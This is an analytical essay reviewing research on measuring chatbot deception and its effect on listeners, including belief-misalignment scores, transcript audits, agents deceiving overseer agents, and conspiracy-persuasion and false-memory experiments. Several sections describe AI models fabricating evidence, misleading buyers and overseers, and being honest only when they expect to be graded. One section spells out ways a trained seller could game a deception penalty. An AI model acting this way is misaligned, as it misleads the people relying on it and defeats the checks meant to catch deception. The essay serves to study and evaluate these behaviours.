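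Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a flat is free of damp, is quiet and has parking. It is damp and noisy but has parking, so φ is (0, 0, 1). The buyer starts out knowing none of this. The chatbot first mentions the parking space and says the seller repainted the back bedroom in March. The buyer then asks about noise, and the chatbot replies that the windows are new.

| | Free of damp | Quiet | Has parking | Distance from the truth |
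|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Buyer's belief at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After the first reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| After the second reply | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The belief misalignment is (1.8 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.15. Both replies are true, so the falsehood count is 0. An honest chatbot that disclosed the damp and the noise might leave the buyer at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), which is 0.3 from the truth and gives a misalignment of −0.6. Deceptive regret would wrongly rate the honest chatbot as more deceptive, at 0.6 compared with 0.55 for the misleading one, because the honest one changed the buyer's mind more.

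The two scores based on the listener's beliefs agreed best with the human ratings, which supports measuring deception by its effect on the listener. But the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 is small for 60 dialogues, so it is weak evidence that comparing beliefs with the truth works better than measuring how much those beliefs change.

The formula can also miss omissions. If the buyer arrives believing that the flat is dry and the chatbot never mentions damp, the belief doesn't change and *M* is 0. Abdulhai and colleagues present one of their charity dialogues as evidence that the score catches omissions. The charity has not yet helped 100 children, the worker never says so, and *M* is 0.25. But in the beliefs they list, the donor was wrong about this from the start. The whole 0.25 comes from two changes after the last utterance. The donor begins to believe that the charity has high administrative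 costs, and stops believing that it plans a kitchen in Kenya, even though the worker describes that plan throughout. These look like errors by the model that estimates beliefs.

### What the scores show about ordinary models

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the eight models they tested deceived in about 26% of dialogue turns under seemingly benign instructions. This figure matches the average of the deception counts for the four tasks, which range from 12% for nutrition advice to 40% for dividing up the items, so it appears to be based on a judge model's verdicts about single utterances, the kind of measurement they argue against. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are also old by now.

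Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models trained with human feedback deceive "at a rate of 43%". This figure seems to be an average misalignment score, not a share of turns. In their results by model, the six models with this or similar training average 0.41 and the two base models average 0.43, so the training made little difference overall, though it made a large difference in particular tasks. Instruction tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's score in the house task from 0.20 to 0.67, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score in the nutrition task from 0.44 to 0.13. They suggest that base models may be too poor at selling to benefit from deception.

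The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.41 doesn't mean "41% deceptive". Raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score about 0.67. In that case, nearly every seller would have left the average buyer better informed. The scores can still be used to rank sellers, but they don't show that a typical seller misleads.

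There is also some reason to doubt the rankings. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.47 when the researchers told it to lie about the house and 0.75 when they told it to be honest. They suggest that safety training makes the model resist the instruction to lie, and that a model told to be honest may overcompensate with caveats. That is possible, but a noisy score would produce the same sort of result.

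### Turning the score into a reward

Because *M* is a single number for a whole dialogue, it can serve as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The model plays the seller, a simulated buyer responds, and at the end the training program computes a reward from the seller's success, the buyer's final beliefs, or both. Training can therefore penalize a reply in the second turn for a false belief that the buyer forms only in the sixth.

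The penalty has to outweigh the reward for deception. Under the earlier assumption, misleading answers bring an offer 60% of the time if buyers don't catch them, and honest answers 20%. Suppose an offer is worth 1 point and the penalty subtracts *w* times *M*. With the values of *M* from the flat example, misleading answers then score 0.6 − 0.15*w* on average and honest ones score 0.2 + 0.6*w*. Honest answers score higher once *w* is above about 0.53.

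Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the house task with several algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the model, gave the best result. The PPO-trained model had a misalignment of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which is the 77.6% reduction in their abstract. They label this version "min-deception", so they apparently rewarded it for low misalignment alone.

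The improvement is large, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The result also comes from only one task, with the same five features throughout. The seller's task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues don't regard this as a significant loss, though a business might. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues, without reinforcement learning, achieved a misalignment of 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward, so a business may prefer that method.

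A model trained on this reward could also learn things other than honesty. Parking counts as much as damp in the formula, so the chatbot could make up for a misleading answer about damp by being accurate about parking. In the example, the buyer was closer to the truth overall after the first reply than before it, even though they were more wrong about the damp. The chatbot could also pad the conversation, since the same harm scores 0.15 over two replies but only 0.03 over ten. Because the changes in between cancel out, only the first and last beliefs matter. A chatbot could therefore deny the damp until the buyer makes an offer, admit it before saying goodbye, and receive the same score as if it had been honest throughout.

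The seller could also mislead the buyer about something that isn't on the list, or find wording that satisfies the model estimating the beliefs without informing a human buyer. These possibilities follow from how the reward works, and have not been observed in the trained sellers. But something similar has happened with another kind of penalty. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalised an agent using a fixed judge, and deception fell at first and then rose again in subtler forms.

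A model might also learn to be honest only when it expects a grade for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each version different beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. These beliefs had little effect on the early version's willingness to lie but a large effect on the late version's. A low misalignment score in testing is weaker evidence about a model like the late version, because the model may behave differently when it believes it is no longer being graded.

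### Auditing what the speaker said

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) judge the transcript without measuring the listener's beliefs. They use *ASSERT*, a Microsoft system for auditing AI models. The auditors define what counts as a violation, one language model invents scenarios, another plays the user, and a third judges the conversations. In their audit of deception, a speaker commits a violation if it says or implies something that conflicts with a set of reference documents or goes beyond what they support. The misstatement must also be important enough to affect what the user believes or decides.

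The judge in the ASSERT audit doesn't try to infer intent, because a transcript can't establish it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instead tells its judge to excuse ordinary mistakes unless there is evidence of deliberate misleading. A chatbot that says a flat is dry with no survey on file would fail the ASSERT audit but might well pass the *Confidently Deceptive* test. If it repeated a survey result that was wrong because of a faulty meter, it would pass both, provided the survey was among the reference documents.

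ASSERT's judge applies ten criteria. Six prohibit behaviour such as inventing evidence, creating a false impression by omission, or giving in to pressure over several turns. The other four require behaviour such as admitting uncertainty when the situation calls for it. Failing any one criterion fails the whole transcript, even if the speaker later corrects itself. A chatbot that denies the damp in its second reply and admits it in its fifth therefore fails, even though its belief misalignment could be as low as an honest chatbot's.

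This rule is more useful for a checker working during the conversation, since the buyer may make an offer after the third reply. But it also counts lies that the buyer never believed, so it is a weaker measure of harm.

Fogliato and colleagues ran 120 scenarios designed to tempt a model into misrepresentation, with up to six turns each. These are the percentages of conversations that passed:

| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
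|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each rated itself the most honest of the three. The judges may favour their own output or apply different standards. Even where their totals are close, they often disagree about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus passed almost the same share of GPT-5.5's transcripts, but both failed only 10 of the 36 that at least one of them failed. Opus was more likely to flag small concessions under pressure, and GPT-5.5 was more likely to flag literal factual errors. Chance alone doesn't explain differences of this size between judges, because when GPT-5.5 judged the same transcripts five more times, the pass rate stayed between 81% and 83%.

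Because one failure fails the whole transcript, the result is also sensitive to small judging errors. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each criterion, independently, and all ten criteria apply. An honest model would then pass only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Fogliato and colleagues make this point in general terms, and warn that more detailed criteria can lower a model's score without any change in its behaviour. GPT-5.5's 82% pass rate therefore doesn't show that it misled the user in the other 18% of conversations.

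### Asking the speaker what it knew

Neither belief misalignment nor ASSERT separates lies from mistakes. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tried to tell them apart by asking the speaker. In their main experiments, one AI agent seeks another's approval for something the second agent should reject, such as code with a security flaw or a proposal that breaks data-protection rules. The researchers told the first agent to get approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared these conversations with ones where it had no such instruction.

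The overseeing agent approved about 8% of requests when the requesting agent had no instruction to deceive. Adding that instruction raised approvals by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Some of the increase is due to persistence, because the instructed agents could keep arguing after a rejection. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, the deceiving agent got its preferred slot in 70% of runs, up from 3% without deception.

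Afterwards, a language model compared the agent's statements with the scenario's documents and flagged any that the documents contradicted. The researchers also asked the agent whether it had believed everything it said, and asked it to list anything it had believed was false. They treat the false claims it admitted to as a lower bound on deliberate deception, since the others may be honest errors or concealed lies.

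In the approval tasks, 65% of conversations with agents told to deceive contained a false claim that the agent acknowledged, and another 13% contained only unacknowledged ones. Agents told to persuade were also told not to fabricate anything, but 57% of their conversations contained false claims, and in about two thirds of those the agent acknowledged none of them. Trying hard to persuade seems to produce false claims even without an instruction to deceive, as it did with the contract bidders that Ying and colleagues studied.

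In an audit of 104 conversations, 23% of the false-claim flags were wrong. Smith and colleagues then corrected five common types of error in the full results, which removed only 6% of the flags (5,843 of 91,114), so a fair number of wrong flags probably remain. Human annotators who later reviewed a sample agreed with 85% of the flags, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance.

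The agents' admissions were not always reliable. In 2,768 conversations, the agent admitted to a falsehood although the scorer had flagged none. The researchers checked the agents' listed statements and found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of these cases (71%), which they reclassified as accurate. They kept the other 795 admissions. Some of the rejected admissions may still have been true, since an agent can lie about something the documents don't cover.

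The scorer has the same limitation. In the code reviews, agents often won approval by asserting things they couldn't know, such as which traffic a load balancer would let through, and the overseer repeated these claims as fact. The scorer didn't count the claims as false because the documents didn't contradict them. Approval rates in that task were almost the same with a flagged falsehood (48%) as without one (44%). The scorer also ignores omissions and misleading emphasis, so the answer about the repainted bedroom would pass.

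Models differed greatly in how often they acknowledged their false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview always did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only 18% of the time. A low rate could mean that a model doesn't recognise its claims as false or that it won't admit to them. The question can't distinguish these, but probes of the model's internal activations might. The question is also easier for these agents than it would be for many deployed chatbots, because an agent explicitly told to deceive can report that it followed its instructions, while a model that learned to mislead people through training on their approval has no such instruction to report.

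## What falsehoods told in conversation do to beliefs

In most of the experiments so far, the listeners were language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. Other researchers have had models mislead human volunteers on purpose and then measured what the volunteers believed.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave their reasons for half believing it, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those with ratings between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a language model that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). The participant's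 description opened the conversation, so the model could respond to their particular reasons. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth. Participants rated the theory again afterward.

Earlier studies had shown that a model can talk committed believers out of a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, which let them compare persuasion toward and away from belief in the same kind of person. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a rise in belief nearly always moved a person away from the truth.

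The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. They prompted it to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. Participants' belief in the theory averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was well within the margin of error.

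The safeguards made little difference. Ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

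The fourth experiment tested four models that were among the most capable at the time. Three of them did largely as the prompt asked:

| Model | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

These effects are larger than GPT-4o's, perhaps partly because the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation. Claude told the smallest share of falsehoods and raised belief the most, while Gemini told the largest share and raised it the least. Lying more therefore didn't guarantee more persuasion, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

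The average shifts were similar, but in the first experiment 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds drastically. The scale probably explains some of the difference, though, because the average participant started above the midpoint and had less room to rise than to fall. Someone who started at 70, for example, could fall by 40 points but rise by only 30.

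Participants also liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, and said it gave them more new information (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10). They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Participants likely preferred the misleading model because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a debunking model had to contradict them. Ratings were much the same with ordinary GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues report that ratings favoured debunking in an analysis that pools all four experiments, but this conflicts with their own discussion and may be a labelling error.

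If the pattern in the first two experiments is typical, a company won't detect a misleading chatbot from its customer satisfaction scores. A developer who trains on those scores may even make the problem worse by rewarding the more misleading responses, much as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users.

### What makes a false case convincing

A language model can produce factual claims much faster than a listener can check them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. An automated system then assessed 466,769 of the models'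 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. The most effective strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction simply to persuade, and tailoring arguments to personal details added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

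Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were rated accurate when the model was prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce conversations with about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to between six and seven.

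The data don't support the conclusion that the persuasion came from the falsehoods. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Instructing one large Llama model to use fabricated information also made it no more persuasive, but this result is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It seems more likely that a model prompted for more facts runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones, which listeners give the same weight because they can't tell them apart.

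False claims are also more convincing when they come with reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received a verdict on each from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. One false headline reported that the American healthcare provider Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a national bus tour with stops in several cities.

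A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved the ratings by a further 0.32 and 0.72 in the same directions. The explanations for false headlines worked less well when their conclusion didn't follow from the facts they gave, so some participants must have been following the reasoning. But doing well on a test of reflective thinking didn't detectably protect people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to accept a false one when it came with an explanation. The explanations were written by GPT-3, which is now a very old model, and a current one would probably write more convincing ones.

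An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also used trivia, and one of its printed examples has the labels reversed. It classifies the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The 2025 version reports results only for the headlines, but the mistake shows that every study of this kind, and every checker, depends on someone first establishing the truth correctly.

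### False memories

A buyer who has viewed the flat has some evidence of their own, such as a memory of a stain on the bedroom wall, but conversation can interfere with that too.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions about it, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera at the place where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. They answered either on a written form, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot running on a language model. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with each answer and elaborate on it, so it would congratulate a participant who said they remembered the camera and add that the camera had probably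 filmed the car. A control group skipped the questioning. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

| How participants were questioned | False memories immediately | False memories after a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the average share of the five false details that participants accepted. Chan and colleagues stress that the false memories from the language-model chatbot did not fade during the week. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled, so the chatbot's own effect shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

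The chatbot in that experiment repeated and praised errors that the questions had already suggested. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that introduced the errors itself. In the study, 180 people read an article. They were then assigned to do nothing more, to read an honest or misleading summary, or to discuss the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot mixed a few false points with the real ones. Participants then had to say which points the article had contained.

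The people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest real ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories. But Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a news report on the study, that the summary's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Each group had only 36 people, which is few for comparing a chatbot with a summary.

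The robbery witnesses became more confident in their false memories, whereas the people who discussed the article with a misleading chatbot became less sure of what they remembered. The praise in the robbery experiment may explain the difference. Either effect could harm the flat's buyer, who might come to remember a dry wall, or might still remember the stain but no longer trust the memory enough to mention it.

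### Requiring accurate arguments

Costello and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard. Their third experiment used ordinary GPT-4o again, but the prompt no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 before. Debunking remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they didn't preregister this experiment separately.

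Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to promote the theory, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the safeguard's success largely to such cases, but their figures suggest a more even split. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly four of the seven points lost, and failures to promote the theory account for the other three.

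GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, behaved similarly without any such instruction. The prompt asked it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, but it complied in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince, and only 3.6% of the claims it made in support of the theories were false. The other three models complied in 88 to 97% of conversations, so a capable model won't necessarily refuse to promote a conspiracy theory. Whether it refuses apparently depends on how the developer trains it.

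A model required to be accurate can still mislead with true statements. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment whose claims were most accurate. In these, ordinary GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, and GPT-4o under the accuracy requirement raised it by 5.1. The model could pick out suggestive facts, omit the context that explained them, or place two true statements side by side to imply a false third one.

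These figures don't prove that true statements alone persuaded people. Some theories have more real oddities behind them than others, and conversations about those theories might be more accurate and more convincing. A few falsehoods also remained despite the requirement, though on average fewer than one per conversation. But the pattern is what one would expect if paltering works.

Requiring the estate agent's chatbot to be accurate would rule out the claim that the flat is dry, but not the answer about the freshly painted bedroom. Ruling out that answer would take a stricter rule that also covers the conclusion the speaker is leading the listener towards. GPT-4o came close to following this rule when it argued against the theory it was meant to promote, since no set of accurate claims properly supported that theory.

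Someone also has to impose the requirement, and an estate agent who wants buyers to think the flat is dry has no reason to add it to the prompt. The estate agent could even instruct the chatbot to do the opposite. The model's developer therefore has to supply any safeguard against dishonest operators, and that safeguard has to keep working when the model is told to ignore it, as GPT-5.2's mostly did.

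### Correcting the listener afterwards

The researchers had an ethical duty to undo any false beliefs they had caused, and they tested correction in the process. After the second rating, each participant who had heard the case for a theory read a notice explaining that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the misleading model's instructions. Its task was to identify and rebut each false claim.

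In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. With ordinary GPT-4o as the misleading model, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails ended at 10%.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the misleading conversation, which is true relative to participants' own starting point. But in the first experiment, people whom the model misled and then corrected still believed their theories about six points more than people who heard only the case against their theory, who ended 12.1 points below their starting point. The comparison isn't exact, because the correcting model had to rebut particular false claims rather than make the best case against the theory. Still, it suggests that the correction didn't remove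 all of the misleading conversation's effect.

The conditions for correction were nearly ideal. It came within minutes, and the correcting model had been told that the speaker had instructions to mislead. Participants had also just confirmed that they understood they had probably heard false claims. Everyone received both this notice and the rebuttals, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A checker observing the estate agent's chatbot would have the transcript but probably not the prompt, and would have to persuade the buyer that something was wrong while the chatbot kept denying it.

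### Whether truth has an advantage

If people found true claims easier to believe than false ones, conversations with AI could make the public better informed even if some speakers were dishonest. It is reasonable to expect true claims to have this advantage, because people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and true claims usually have more evidence behind them. But someone who is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

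The averages in Costello and colleagues' experiments support the case against. But their participants were unsure and had to judge claims they couldn't check. The result might differ when people know something about the question and stand to lose money by getting it wrong.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasion in conversation affects people's answers to a quiz. Each of 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who was paid for being convincing. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

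| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions, raising accuracy by 12 points when it was truthful and lowering it by 15 when it was deceptive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more absolute words, such as "completely", and that this statistically explained a small part of its lead. The effects were more lopsided in a later experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. From a starting point of 75.3%, truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 17.5.

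These figures don't show whether truthful or deceptive arguments had the advantage, because we don't know how many answers people were sure of. Deception seems to come out ahead, but people who already get 70% right have more room to fall than to rise. Claude's truthful arguments corrected about two fifths of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong, and its deceptive arguments spoiled only about a fifth of those they would have got right, so by that measure the truthful arguments did better. However, people must have known some of the right answers rather than guessed them. If they knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of their guesses right, every 100 questions would include 30 wrong guesses to correct and 30 right guesses to spoil, and deception would be slightly ahead again.

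The same problem affects a finding by Danry and colleagues, who report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or more emotional. But a person who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point if the AI system confirms it, and three if the system denies it. The larger effect of deceptive explanations therefore seems to reflect people's starting ratings more than the appeal of falsehood.

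Truthful arguments gained an advantage over deceptive ones as the quiz went on. People's compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its truthful arguments showed no reliable decline. Among participants who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before that question to 60.5% afterwards. Apparently, they noticed that Claude was wrong on a question they knew and then discounted its other arguments. Compliance with human persuaders showed no such drop.

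This defence may be much weaker outside a quiz. In the quiz, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the researchers had warned participants that their partner's input might not be helpful. If a chatbot lies to a home buyer only about damp and answers honestly about parking, windows and council tax, the buyer has few chances to notice a lie, and the honest answers may lead the buyer to trust it somewhat.

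The clearest sign that truth has an advantage comes from what people were willing to say in public. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to post it. After debunking conversations, the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would post in its favour by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no clear change.

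The overall comparison depends heavily on GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking affected posts 28 times as much as promoting the theory did, but this includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Among conversations where the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about three to one. One possible explanation for this still large difference is that people worry about their reputation when they share something doubtful, although nobody actually published their posts.

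The evidence so far suggests that people don't respond much more strongly to truth than to falsehood when they are unsure and can't check. Truth has a greater advantage when something restrains the speaker, or when listeners can test its claims or have a reputation to protect. With ordinary GPT-4o, misleading conversations would raise average belief in these theories if they were only slightly more common than debunking ones. Under the accuracy requirement, which restrains the speaker, they would have to be about 2.4 times as common.

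### What one short conversation cannot show

Most of these results are ratings that people gave a few minutes after talking to a model. A participant whose rating rises from 55 to 69 has gone from being unsure about a theory to leaning towards it, but may not act any differently. The quiz comes closer to measuring behaviour because wrong answers cost money, but the stakes were small and participants weren't allowed to search the web. Someone buying a flat has much more to lose, and can commission a survey to check what they've been told.

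Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues had no control group and rely instead on earlier studies, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. They also argue that a wish to please would have affected the social media posts as much as the belief ratings, whereas the misleading conversations mainly affected the ratings. This is a fair point, but moving a slider is an easier way to please a researcher than writing a post supporting a conspiracy theory.

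Little is known about how long the changes last. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. False beliefs about facts might last longer, or they might fade faster, particularly if people later come across the truth. Costello and colleagues took their last measurement straight after the corrective conversation, so their results don't show whether the correction or the false belief would last longer.

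The participants were also unusually attentive. Researchers had recruited them to discuss a single topic one-on-one with an AI system for several minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot, and people outside an experiment would also encounter competing sources and distractions. But people who turn to a chatbot for advice may trust it more than volunteers do after a consent form has warned them about inaccurate information. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

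None of these experiments followed people who relied on the same misleading assistant for months. Repetition might strengthen a false belief, or it might give people more chances to notice that the assistant is misleading them, as the quiz takers did with Claude.

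## How often listeners notice that they are being misled

Listeners who can tell that a chatbot's claim is false have little need of a second system to point it out. The first experiments on whether listeners notice used a language model in place of a person. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a model answer multiple-choice questions about a long story. The model saw only a summary of the story, an excerpt or nothing, but it could question an assistant, GPT-4, which had the full text. When the assistant was told to lie subtly, the answering model's accuracy was 3.6 to 7 percentage points lower than with an honest assistant. When the assistant was trying to help but had been given a wrong answer as the correct one, accuracy was 15 to 23 points lower.

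The sincere assistant did more harm than the deceptive one, possibly because safety training had made GPT-4 less likely to lie. An estate agent who gives a chatbot a falsified survey might therefore mislead more buyers than one who tells it to lie about an accurate survey. Readers also did much better with the deceptive assistant than with no assistant, so their results gave them no reason to stop using it.

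The closest test with people may be the quiz run by Liu and colleagues. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people still gave the right one slightly more than half the time. The quiz mixed honest and deceptive advice, so it doesn't show how people judge an assistant that is always wrong.

### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model arguing for an assigned answer. The instructions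 warned that the advisor might not always be correct.

On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. These are the percentages who switched on the fifth question:

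| Participants' view of the fifth question | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Advisor right half the time | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |

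When participants received feedback, they relied much less on the advisor that had been wrong. Without feedback, the advisor's record had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it, even when the advisor was arguing them out of a correct answer they were sure of.

Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the advisor fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed it. When there are only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. Participants also couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong, and thought honest error (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as an instruction to mislead them (5.9).

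### Rejecting the claim but not the source

Participants without feedback did resist some of the false claims. On the first four questions of the third experiment, participants who disagreed with the advisor changed their minds 81% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong. But those who had rejected about half of the wrong advisor's claims were no more wary of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

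The design also made that conclusion hard to reach. For each participant, the researchers chose four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The advisor that was always right disputed the two wrong answers, and the one that was always wrong disputed the two right ones. Either way, the participant saw the advisor agree with two answers and dispute the other two.

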